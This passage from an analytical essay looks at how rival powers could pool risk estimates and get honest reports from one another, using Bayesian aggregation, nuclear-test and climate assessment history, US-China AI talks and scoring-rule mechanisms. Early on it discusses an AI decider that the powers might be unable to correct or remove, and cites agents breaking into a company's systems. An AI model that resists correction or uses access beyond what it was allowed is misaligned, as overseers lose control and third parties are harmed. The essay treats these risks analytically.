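The accuracy argument depends on the AI being unbiased. Ten past cases with known true values would usually expose a bias of half a unit in a system with a standard deviation of 0.54. But an unprecedented initiative has no comparable past cases, and a system may behave differently in a real decision than in a test. A flaw in its training could also affect every decision it makes for all five powers.

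Joint ownership doesn't guarantee joint control either. If one power trains the system, supplies its data or runs the computers, it may have what Aghion and Tirole called real authority. If it secretly changed the model, it would control a decision that the four others had promised to accept. The powers would need proof that the AI follows the agreed rule and that nobody has altered the model.

Enforcement is the hardest problem. If an AI only announces its decisions, the powers can reject them, as Argentina rejected the Beagle Channel court's ruling. An AI with enough force to make the powers obey would solve that problem by becoming a shared authority, but they might then be unable to correct or remove it. It would hold more power than any of the five had before, and anyone who captured it would gain that power. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reason to doubt that developers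 can yet keep a highly capable system within its limits.

The powers could let the AI decide but keep control of the means of acting, with a delay during which any three of them could cancel an approval. This would protect them against many of the AI's mistakes, but it would not stop a power from going ahead after a refusal.

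## Joint assessment of risks by rival powers

The five powers could combine their evidence themselves instead of handing it to a single decider. The curse arises because their estimates differ. If all five work from one joint estimate, none is more optimistic than the rest, so it no longer matters that any of them could act alone.

When errors are independent and equally large, the best joint estimate is the average. With five powers, the average has an error with a standard deviation of 0.45. The harmful initiative then goes ahead 1.3% of the time and the good one 98.7%, compared with 3.1% and 96.9% under a majority vote. A majority vote would need nine powers to do better.

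Pooling estimates works better than voting because a vote ignores how strong each opinion is. Suppose the five estimates are +0.1, +0.1, +0.2, −1.5 and −2.0. The initiative wins the vote 3 to 2, even though the three powers in favor are nearly indifferent and the two against have strong evidence. The average estimate is −0.62, and the combined evidence makes the initiative about 490 times as likely to be harmful as good.

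The advantage of averaging estimates over voting grows with the stakes. If good and harmful initiatives are equally common and five estimates average m, the odds that the initiative is good are e^(10m). The powers should go ahead when those odds exceed c, the harm divided by the gain, so they can set the threshold for m to match the stakes exactly. A vote only lets them require three, four or five approvals.

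| Harm relative to gain (c) | Best vote | Payoff with that vote | Bar for the average estimate | Payoff with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | +0.47 | 0 | +0.49 |
| 10 | 4 of 5 | +0.40 | 0.23 | +0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5 of 5 | +0.16 | 0.69 | +0.34 |

Pooling information doubles the payoff when a catastrophe is possible, but for ordinary stakes the gain over a vote hardly justifies the time and money it takes.

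One bad estimate also affects an average more than a vote. If one power overrates the harmful initiative by ten units, the average rises by two, and the initiative goes ahead 98.7% of the time. Taking the median would limit the damage but give up most of averaging's advantage over voting. The powers would do better to ask why one estimate is so far from the others.

### When the powers share data

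A simple average gives every estimate the same weight, which is wrong if several estimates rest on the same data. Suppose four powers rely on one study and the fifth has its own, equally good one. Averaging the five estimates counts the first study four times, and the harmful initiative goes ahead 11.3% of the time. Weighting the two studies equally lowers this to 7.9%.

This mistake can also occur, less obviously, even when every power has its own evidence. Suppose that each of five powers has read the same public study and done a private one, and reports the average of the two. Averaging the five reports gives the public study half the total weight, although it is only one of six studies. The harmful initiative then goes ahead 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% if the powers share all six studies and weight them equally.

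Averaging probabilities causes a different problem. If five powers each think there is a 70% chance that the initiative is good, the average is 70%. But if each started from even odds and reached that figure from independent evidence, the combined odds are 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. If all five got that figure from the same study, 70% is correct. When the harm is ten times the gain, the powers should go ahead in the first case and refuse in the second. They can't tell which case they are in from the five figures alone, so they have to compare the evidence behind them.

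### How rational parties would come to agree

Aumann's theorem, from *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), applies even when two parties compare only their conclusions. If they reason correctly from the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means each party knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

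To prove this, suppose both powers' estimates of the chance of harm are common knowledge, and the first power's is 30%. In every situation consistent with what is common knowledge, the first power's evidence would lead it to 30%, so the chance of harm across all those situations together is also 30%. By the same argument, the second power's estimate equals the chance of harm across the same situations. Since the two powers share a prior, they must give that set of situations the same probability of harm, so the second power's estimate is also 30%.

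Aumann didn't explain how the probabilities would become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described a process in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). The two parties take turns announcing their current probabilities and revise them after each announcement. If each has only finitely many possible pieces of evidence, they reach the same probability after finitely many turns.

Suppose nine scenarios are equally likely, and an initiative is harmful only in scenarios 3 and 4. Power A learns from its evidence whether the true scenario is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Power B learns from its own evidence whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The true scenario is 1.

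1. A knows that the truth is in 1–3 and announces a one-third chance of harm.
2. B knows that it is in 1–4 and announces one half. A's figure doesn't help B yet, because A would also have said one third if its evidence had pointed to 4–6.
3. A repeats one third.
4. B now reasons that if A's evidence had pointed to 4–6, B's own announcement would have narrowed this to scenario 4, and A would have announced certain harm. B rules out scenario 4 and agrees on one third.

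A's second announcement changed B's mind, even though it was identical to the first, because A had made it after hearing B. Government negotiators also repeat themselves, but they usually give the other side no reason to think they have reconsidered.

Rival powers can agree on the probability of harm without having pooled their evidence. Suppose that a mixture of two substances is harmful if exactly one of them is unstable and safe otherwise. Each substance independently has a 50% chance of being unstable, and each power has tested a different one. Whatever its result, each power will estimate a 50% chance of harm. Repeating these estimates to each other would teach them nothing, but sharing their test results would show whether the mixture is harmful.

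The weakest assumption is the common prior. Suppose that the five powers share all their evidence and the average estimate is +0.3, which multiplies the odds that the initiative is good by 20. A government that started at even odds is now 95% confident that the initiative is good, while one that started at 1% is only 17% confident, though both have reasoned correctly. A second, equally strong body of evidence in favor would raise these figures to 99.8% and 80%, so further research brings the governments closer to agreement, but slowly.

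In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Robin Hanson argued that rational people who agree sufficiently about where their priors came from must have the same priors. A government that traces its starting assumptions to its own history and training has little reason to think them more accurate than a rival's. That may be the right standard for an ideal reasoner, but a defence ministry seems unlikely to apply it.

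### How far to move towards an equal

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of the problem, in which a person learns that an epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to get the answer right, disagrees with them. Under the conciliatory view, the person should become much less confident and perhaps suspend judgment.

By 2025 critics had declared that there was no hope for conciliationism. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin defends it with the example of two equally good copy-editors who check the same article. One finds 76 mistakes and the other finds 70. Neither is tired or distracted, and both recount. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither has a reason to think it is the other.

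Justin endorses Adam Elga's argument for giving both opinions equal weight. If each editor were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after a long series of articles each would conclude that he or she had the better record, even though no one had checked any answers. In the five-power case, equal weight follows from the arithmetic. If one power's estimate is +0.6 and an equally accurate rival's is −0.8, the average is −0.1 and the first power should hold back.

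The most contested part of the view is independence, the requirement that a person not dismiss a peer because of the reasoning in dispute. For example, an editor who counts 76 mistakes can't use that count to conclude that a peer's different count is wrong. Governments often violate this requirement by treating a rival's conclusion as proof of the rival's bias.

Thomas Kelly objected with examples of absurd disagreement. In Justin's version, a colleague who is usually reliable about history announces that the Black Death never happened. It would be silly to become unsure that it did, yet the main reason for dismissing the colleague is the evidence that it happened. David Christensen answered that a joke or a lost bet would explain such a bizarre claim better than an honest error would. Justin prefers a narrower requirement to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt.

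Christensen's answer is awkward for rival powers because insincerity is often a good explanation of a disagreement between governments, though seldom of one between copy-editors. A power can therefore nearly always find an independent reason to discount what it hears. Justin also leaves open whether evidence about one's own reliability should change one's beliefs about the world at all, and argues only that if it should, the conciliatory view probably follows.

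A power that adjusts its risk estimate toward the others' should report the estimate it held before it heard theirs. If it reports the adjusted estimate, the group counts some of the evidence twice.

### Detecting nuclear tests

In July and August 1958, scientists chosen by the governments of eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. They examined each method of detection in turn and, in a unanimous report, proposed a network of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, with inspections where the signals were ambiguous.

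The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban. Talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began on 31 October, and by early November all three had stopped testing.

But the experts' conclusions about underground tests relied heavily on a single American explosion in 1957. Every delegation used the same limited data, so their agreement could not reduce the error in it. New American tests in October 1958 indicated that small underground explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet government suspected the new data were a pretext and refused to reopen the agreed findings. A second technical group met in late 1959 but failed to agree, and the delegations attached rival statements to its report. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection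 was easier, and left underground testing legal.

The next attempt took much longer and went better. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, to which governments again sent their own specialists. Its narrow mandate was to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data, but not to judge whether that system would be adequate for verifying a ban, since governments were most likely to instruct their experts on that question. The group worked by consensus for twenty years and ran three large trials, in which participating countries recorded the same earthquakes and explosions and compared the results.

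The group's design became the basis for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That system has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The treaty is still not in force, because any one of 44 named states can block it by not ratifying, and several have not ratified, including the United States and China.

### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its parties to convene expert panels and review the controls at least every four years. The parties agree on who chairs the panels, and the chairs of the scientific panel recruit researchers from around the world. Those scientists write their own summary, including the ranges of uncertainty, and governments don't edit it. A separate panel on technology and economics, which includes engineers from industry, aims for consensus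 but must report minority views.

The original protocol would have halved the use of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons, by the end of the century. In response to the first assessments, the parties agreed in 1990 to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. The technology panel deserves much of the credit, because its engineers could show that substitutes existed, which kept the cost of the decision low. If substitutes had been expensive, the parties might have argued for years over the same atmospheric evidence.

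Climate change is closer to that case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, does no research of its own. Governments nominate authors and elect the bureau that selects them. The authors attach calibrated terms to their findings ("likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%). Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, with the authors present to prevent inaccurate changes. A government that disagrees can have its view recorded.

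At the approval meeting in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the claim that people were changing the climate, and delegates debated a single adjective for hours before settling on "discernible" human influence. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because the groupings might have affected who had to pay. The charts stayed in the longer report, which governments accept without approving each line.

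Line-by-line approval gives every government some ownership of the findings, so none can easily disown them later, but it also gives each one a chance to weaken a warning. A warning that needed the consent of all five powers would fail 57.8% of the time, as often as a ban that needed their consent. A summary that gives the range of estimates avoids much of this problem, because a government that doubts the warning can widen the range without suppressing the warning.

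Approval doesn't guarantee action either. Governments had the IPCC's findings when they negotiated the climate treaties of 1992 and 2015, yet global emissions continued to rise. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Governments had requested the report themselves and had approved its summary two months earlier. Unlike the ozone negotiators, the governments in the climate talks disagreed less about the evidence than about who should bear the cost of acting on it.

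### Assessing advanced AI

The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than a hundred experts contribute. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but the writers control the content. They describe where experts disagree and make no policy recommendations. Avoiding recommendations protects their independence, but it also lets governments praise the report without acting on it.

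The United Nations has created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. They are to summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it does not cover some of the initiatives that rival powers would most fear.

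Both bodies rely mainly on published research and on what developers choose to disclose. Neither can require a government or company to hand over its internal test results, which may contain the decisive evidence about a new system.

The governments of the two leading AI powers could share such evidence directly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

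In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list that topic (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A week after the speech, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

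The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

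So far the two governments have promised to exchange views and have reached an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but they have not announced a joint estimate of any particular risk. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel may be the more useful half of the arrangement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for using it. He adds that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

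The reporting threshold affects what a power can learn when its rival reports no incidents. Suppose a dangerous type of system has a 60% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, and a safe type has a 10% chance. If the rival reports every incident, a year without a report cuts the odds that its systems are dangerous by more than half. If it reports only a quarter of them, a year without a report cuts the odds by 13%. Without an agreed threshold, the other power can't tell how much of this reduction to assume.

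Even a perfect channel would provide evidence only after something had gone wrong. For an irreversible initiative, the powers need evidence beforehand, so exchanging testing methods matters more. If both governments used the same tests, they could compare results without revealing how their models work. But any blind spot in those tests would then cause the same error in both governments' estimates.

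Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so each side has reason to fear that what it discloses will help the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a first conversation about how each country sees the risks. The Geneva experts also began with a narrow technical question, but they met after both governments had shown interest in a ban. Trump, by contrast, said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

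### Secret evidence

Pooling evidence still helps when only some of the five powers contribute but all five act on the joint estimate, as the table shows.

| Powers that contribute evidence | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

A pool of four is safer than a majority vote of all five (3.1%), but a pool of three is not. If two powers refuse to disclose anything, the group should therefore hold a vote, in which those two can take part without revealing their evidence. (These figures assume that a power's decision to withhold has nothing to do with what its evidence shows. A power that discloses only the favourable half is misreporting.)

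A government could also share its conclusion but keep the source secret, as intelligence services normally do with each other. This makes duplicated evidence very hard to spot. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials gave great weight to claims about mobile weapons laboratories that an informant known as Curveball had invented. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the American analysts who relied on his reports could not question him.

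Rival powers can use cryptography to average their risk estimates without revealing them. If there are five powers, each splits its estimate into five random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the five numbers it holds and announces the total. The five totals add up to the sum of the original estimates, so everyone can calculate the average, and each power's estimate stays secret unless the other four combine their numbers. But the powers can't tell from the average whether four of them used the same study, or whether one entered an absurdly high number.

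### Evidence that is dangerous to share

Some evidence about a risk can cause the harm if it spreads. In the airborne-HIV example from Bostrom and colleagues, most of the scientists oppose publication, but one mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

A larger panel increases this danger because any member can leak. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is 4.9% for a panel of five and 33.1% for a panel of forty. Enlarging a panel to make its assessment more accurate and representative therefore brings back the unilateralist's curse inside the panel.

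The powers could let a few people examine the dangerous details and tell everyone else only how large the risk is. They could also hold the examination at a secure site and let no documents leave. Under both methods, the excluded experts have to trust the ones in the room, and so few assessors are more likely to all miss the same flaw. For AI, the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan has suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. For example, two governments could tell each other that a type of safeguard had failed without explaining how to defeat it.

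### Experts who speak for governments

Governments are more likely to give secret data to experts they have chosen, and to act on their conclusions, but they can also tell these experts what to conclude. The Soviet delegation to Geneva in 1958 included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The delegation's acceptance of a control network was useful partly because it signalled what Moscow might agree to. The experts' closeness to government also made their findings hard to revise once they had become a negotiating position.

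Experts who serve in a personal capacity can follow the evidence more freely, but they may know less, and governments can easily ignore them. A personal appointment also gives little protection to someone whose employer, funding or family depends on their home government. At the IPCC, scientists write the long reports and government delegates approve the summaries, so readers can compare the two and see what the delegates removed.

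The Group of Scientific Experts avoided part of the problem through its trials. A government could tell its seismologists what to argue, but stations in other countries had recorded the same earthquake. Rival powers could do something similar with AI by having their testers try the same list of dangerous tasks on the same openly available model. The testers could then compare results task by task and trace each difference to its cause before they had to assess a system that any of their governments wanted to use.

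## Getting honest risk estimates from rivals

Pooling does better than a vote only if the five powers report what they believe. A power has a reason to misreport when its report can change the decision and it expects honest reporting to lead to the wrong one. Even a government acting in good faith may exaggerate a danger to save everyone from what it sees as a mistake, if it trusts its own analysts more than its rivals'. Governments with conflicting aims have further reasons to mislead.

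Suppose the five powers put the chance that an initiative ends in disaster at 2, 4, 6, 10 and 12%, and they have agreed to halt it if the average of their estimates is above 7%. The honest average is 6.8%, so the initiative goes ahead. The fifth power can force a halt by reporting 14%, which raises the average to 7.2%. The first power could cancel this by reporting zero instead of 2%, but the fifth could then report 16%.

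The most worried power can always halt the initiative by reporting a high enough risk, because the others cannot report a risk below zero to offset it. A single report above 35% is enough, even if the other four powers report no risk. Averaging probabilities against a low threshold therefore gives every power a veto, which brings back the spoiler case.

### When the median keeps powers honest

The median of the five reports is 6%, and the fifth power can't raise it, because its report is above the median whether it gives 12%, 14% or 100%. It could move the median only by reporting less than 6%, which would lower the joint estimate that it wants to raise.

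Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied which voting rules of this kind give nobody a reason to lie. He assumed that each voter has a favourite result, likes other results less the further they are from it on either side, and reports only the favourite. Among rules that treat voters equally and never miss a chance to make everyone better off, the only ones that give nobody a reason to lie are those that take the median of the reports, sometimes with a few fixed ballots added in advance.

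The fixed ballots determine how strict the rule is. If the powers add three ballots at 100% and one at zero, the median of all nine is 10%, the second-highest real report, so the initiative halts. With these ballots, it halts whenever at least two powers put the risk above 7%. With a fixed bar, every rule in Moulin's family is equivalent to a k-of-n vote.

A compromise is to drop the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. This prevents the fifth power from forcing a halt, but the fourth can still force one by reporting 12%.

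| Joint estimate | Honest result | Result if the fifth power reports 14% | Can the fourth or fifth power force a halt alone? | Harmful initiative goes ahead in the five-power case, with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.8% | 7.2% | Either can | 1.3% |
| Average without highest and lowest | 6.7% | 6.7% | The fourth can | About 1.8% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | Neither can | 3.1% |

The last column shows a drawback of using the median. Like a vote, the median doesn't reflect how far apart the estimates are, so three powers that see little risk prevail even if the other two have found a specific fault.

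Even when the group uses the median, a power can also still misreport its risk estimate to get the outcome it wants. Moulin's result concerns what voters want, which can differ from what they believe. Suppose the first power thinks the risk is 2% but wants a halt because the initiative would benefit a rival. If it reports 100%, the median rises from 6% to 10% and the initiative halts.

Moulin also assumes that voters know what they want before the vote. A power that would change its mind after seeing its rivals' evidence may do better by misreporting, as Austen-Smith and Banks found for majority votes.

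### Rewards for accuracy

The powers could instead pay for accurate estimates. A proper scoring rule pays or fines forecasters after the event so that they expect to do best by reporting their real beliefs. One common version sets the fine in proportion to the square of the gap between the report and the outcome, with disaster counting as 1 and no disaster as 0. A power that believes the risk is q and reports r expects to pay

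q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

times the maximum fine. The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals q, so honesty is the cheapest choice.

But small lies are also cheap. If the maximum fine is $1 billion, the fifth power expects to pay $105.6 million if it honestly reports 12%, and $106 million if it reports 14%. The lie costs it $400,000, which a government worried about a catastrophe would gladly pay. The maximum fine would have to be $2.5 trillion to deter a power that values the halt at $1 billion.

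Even that calculation assumes the outcome becomes known. If the fifth power's lie halts the initiative, nobody learns whether it would have ended in disaster, so the power can't be fined for lying. It also escapes the $105.6 million, which gives it another reason to force the halt. Replacing the fine with a reward creates the opposite problem, because a power that earns money only if the initiative goes ahead has a reason to understate the risk. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same difficulty on an admissions committee. A member who can effectively veto an applicant can always make the outcome match her rating by rating the applicant badly.

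A different problem arises if a catastrophe would leave nobody to collect the fine. The first part of the formula then disappears, and the power expects to pay only (1 − q)r². This is lowest when r is zero, so every power does best by reporting no risk, whatever it believes.

Paying in advance solves part of this. The worried power receives $1 now and repays a larger sum if there has been no disaster by an agreed date. Ignoring interest, a power that puts the risk at 12% should agree to repay up to $1.14, while one that puts it at 2% should agree to no more than $1.02, so the terms it accepts reveal its estimate. But someone has to make it repay, and the bet still tests the estimate only if the initiative goes ahead.

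### Decision markets

Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to make decisions. In a decision market, experts bet on what would follow from each option. The decision-maker chooses the option with the best forecast and voids the bets on the others.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how voiding bets on the option not chosen can reward dishonesty. Suppose a manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert corrects only A's figure, the manager still hires B and voids the bets on A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert profits from correcting A's figure even though B was the better choice.

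Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always picks the best-looking option, no scoring rule can prevent this kind of manipulation in a market. Chen and colleagues extended the result, proving that strict incentives for honesty are possible only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast. If the decision-maker never takes an option, experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given report, so the score can't reward each of them for being honest about it.

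The remedy is to occasionally choose at random and to increase the payments on options that are unlikely to be chosen. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, the market multiplies its payments by 100. Experts then don't care which option wins, because the larger payment exactly offsets the smaller chance of receiving it.

For an irreversible initiative, this means sometimes going ahead after forecasts have shown that it is probably harmful. Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times the gain and half of all initiatives are harmful. Going ahead with 1% of the initiatives that the powers would otherwise refuse would lose about 5 units per initiative, while honest pooling gains only 0.34. Pooling stays worthwhile only if the random chance is below about 7 in 10,000, and the market would then have to multiply payments by about 1,500. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows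 without limit as the chance approaches zero. The powers would also have to believe that their rivals would go through with a catastrophe because a random draw required it.

This analysis leaves out any stake the experts have in the decision itself, which for governments would be the main stake. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* observes that manipulating forecasts for an option can cost nothing, because the organisers void the bets if that option isn't chosen. A government could therefore place bets that make an initiative look terrible and get its money back when the others reject it.

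Real losses may not deter a government either. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham analyse a manipulator who wants to raise the predicted probability of an event and doesn't care about losing money. In equilibrium, the manipulator pretends to have received one of the strongest possible pieces of evidence. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far a single trade can move the price, which would limit manipulation but also restrict an honest power with decisive evidence. If the market price is 5% and no power can move it by more than two points, a power that has found a fatal flaw can raise it only to 7%.

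### Comparing the reports with each other

Peer prediction scores each report against someone else's, so it doesn't need a known outcome. Simply paying people for agreeing doesn't work. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A rater who has had a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good one, so if she is paid for agreeing, she will falsely report a good experience.

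Peer prediction removes this temptation in three steps.

1. A central body takes the first rater's report and calculates how likely it makes a good report from the second. This is 54% after a bad report and 71% after a good one.
2. The second rater reports.
3. The first rater's score is the logarithm of the probability that step 1 gave to what the second rater reported.

If a rater with a bad experience expects the second rater to be honest, her expected score is −0.69 for admitting it and −0.75 for hiding it, so she should admit it. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying the payments to outweigh any outside interest in the result. But the two scores differ so little that if a power gained $1 billion from hiding a bad test result, each point would have to be worth roughly $15 billion.

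Honesty is also only one of the equilibria. Suppose two powers test an AI system with the same probabilities as in the example, and both always report a good result. Neither can improve its score by switching to a bad report while the other keeps reporting good results. Each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if both are honest, so both would score higher by declaring every system safe. They wouldn't need a secret agreement, since each could work this out alone.

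The central body has to know how likely each result is for a good system and for a bad one. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from past ratings, which an unprecedented initiative doesn't have. If a power has private reasons to disagree with them, it may distort its report to compensate.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, works even if the central body doesn't know these probabilities. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a bonus. Suppose the central body asks people whether their tests found a serious fault. They predict that 20% will say yes, but 40% do. A "yes" scores ln(40/20), or +0.69, and a "no" scores ln(60/80), or −0.29. People who found a fault tend to expect more "yes" answers than others do, so they expect "yes", their honest answer,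 to be more common than the group predicts.

Prelec's original proof needs many respondents, although later versions work with small groups. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes several experiments that asked participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. Rival powers could adapt this method by having a neutral team plant a known fault in some test systems, which would expose a power that never reported faults. But like peer prediction, the truth serum compares answers only with each other, so it can't prevent powers from coordinating on a false answer.

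### Bets on a rival's report

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed a more powerful version of this idea in the 1980s. They showed that if one party's information is evidence about another's, payments can generally get both to reveal what they know.

With the probabilities from the product example, a power with a bad test result sees a 54% chance that its rival will report a good one, and a power with a good result sees a 71% chance. Suppose any power that reports a bad result must accept a bet. It collects $1.15 if its rival also reports a bad result and pays $1 if the rival reports a good one. On average, an honest power breaks even, while a power that has a good result but reports a bad one to force a halt loses 38 cents. If the halt is worth $1 billion to that power, raising the $1 stake to about $2.6 billion, and the $1.15 in proportion, removes the incentive to lie.

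The stakes rise quickly as the powers' evidence becomes less closely related. If the two percentages were 54% and 55%, the stakes would have to be about $46 billion. The powers would also have to agree on the percentages, have the money and pay when they lose.

Even unlimited payments may not secure the best decision if a power has more than one secret. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that payments generally can't do so when each party's private information has several parts, affects the other parties' interests and is independent of what the others know.

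Suppose one power knows both how much it alone would gain from an initiative and how the initiative would affect each of the five powers. In the first case, it gains 3 for itself, but each power, including itself, loses 1, so it comes out 2 ahead while the five together lose 2. In the second, it has no special gain, but each power gains 2, so it again comes out 2 ahead and the five together gain 10. The initiative should go ahead only in the second case, but the power is equally keen in both. Any payment that persuades it to give up the initiative in the first case would therefore do the same in the second.

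Correlated evidence could solve this problem, because a power that knows the initiative would benefit everyone should expect its rivals to have favourable evidence too. Crémer and McLean's bets could then distinguish the two cases, but only if the body that sets them knows what evidence each power expects its rivals to have.

### How honest people are without rewards

Experiments suggest that many people don't always lie when lying would benefit them, although most of this theory assumes they do. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, put participants into groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could keep a token or contribute it to the group. A contributed token paid every member 1.1 tokens in a good round and nothing in a bad one. Each participant received a private signal that was right 80% of the time and then sent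 the others a message, "High" or "Low".

In theory, the messages should be uninformative. If people believed them, anyone with a low signal would gain by sending "High" to encourage the others to contribute. Everyone would then send "High", so nobody would have a reason to believe it.

When participants could gain by lying, 98% of their messages were truthful after a high signal and 89% after a low one. Of the 96 participants who could send messages, 75 were truthful in all ten rounds. Most decisions followed the majority of three pieces of information: the participant's own signal and the two messages.

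Participants were less honest when they had more to gain from lying. In the original game, lying about a low signal was worth about 14% of a token if the others were honest and followed the majority. The researchers raised this to about 26% in one version by making contributions valuable even in bad rounds, and to about 28% in another by making the signals less accurate. Participants lied significantly more often in both versions, and messages improved their decisions less. They also lied substantially more when they had to choose in advance what message to send after each possible signal. This suggests that governments may be less honest too, because they usually settle their negotiating positions before a meeting.

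In *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, Cox, De Geest and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with 189 participants in groups of 3, 7 and 21. Signals were right 70% of the time. A liar in a larger group can mislead more people, but one message is less likely to tip the majority. They calculated that liars would gain the most in groups of 7 and the least in groups of 21, so they expected participants to be least honest in groups of 7 and most honest in groups of 21.

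| Group size | Expected gain from lying, as a share of the participant's tokens | Truthful messages after a low signal | Contributed after a wrong high signal, without messages | Contributed after a wrong high signal, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.6% | 79% | 73% | 51% |
| 7 | 43.1% | 75% | 78% | 40% |
| 21 | 23.9% | 75% | 70% | 36% |

Truthfulness fell slightly as groups grew and did not recover in the largest. Cox and colleagues suggest that participants may have more readily noticed how many people they could sway than how rarely one message would matter. But messages helped more in larger groups, because the extra information outweighed the extra lies. In sessions with groups of 21, messages cut the share of participants who contributed after a misleadingly high signal from 70% to 36%.

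Mostly honest reports can be dangerous if the group assumes they are all honest. Suppose each of the five powers reaches a yes-or-no verdict that is right 84.1% of the time, and a majority of reports decides. If everyone reports honestly, a harmful initiative goes ahead 3.1% of the time. This rises to 10.5% if the powers report 11% of their unfavourable verdicts as favourable, and to 26.5% if they misreport a quarter of them. In the last case, requiring four favourable reports would lower the rate to 6.5% and still pass 88.9% of good initiatives, so a group that knows roughly how often its members lie can partly correct for the lying.

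Governments may lie more often than these students did. The students earned about $18 on average in the first experiment and $27 in the second, so honesty cost them little. On the other hand, participants never saw each other's signals, so liars could not be exposed. A government would risk more by lying if its analysts, allies or rivals might later reveal the truth.

### Questioning AI advisers

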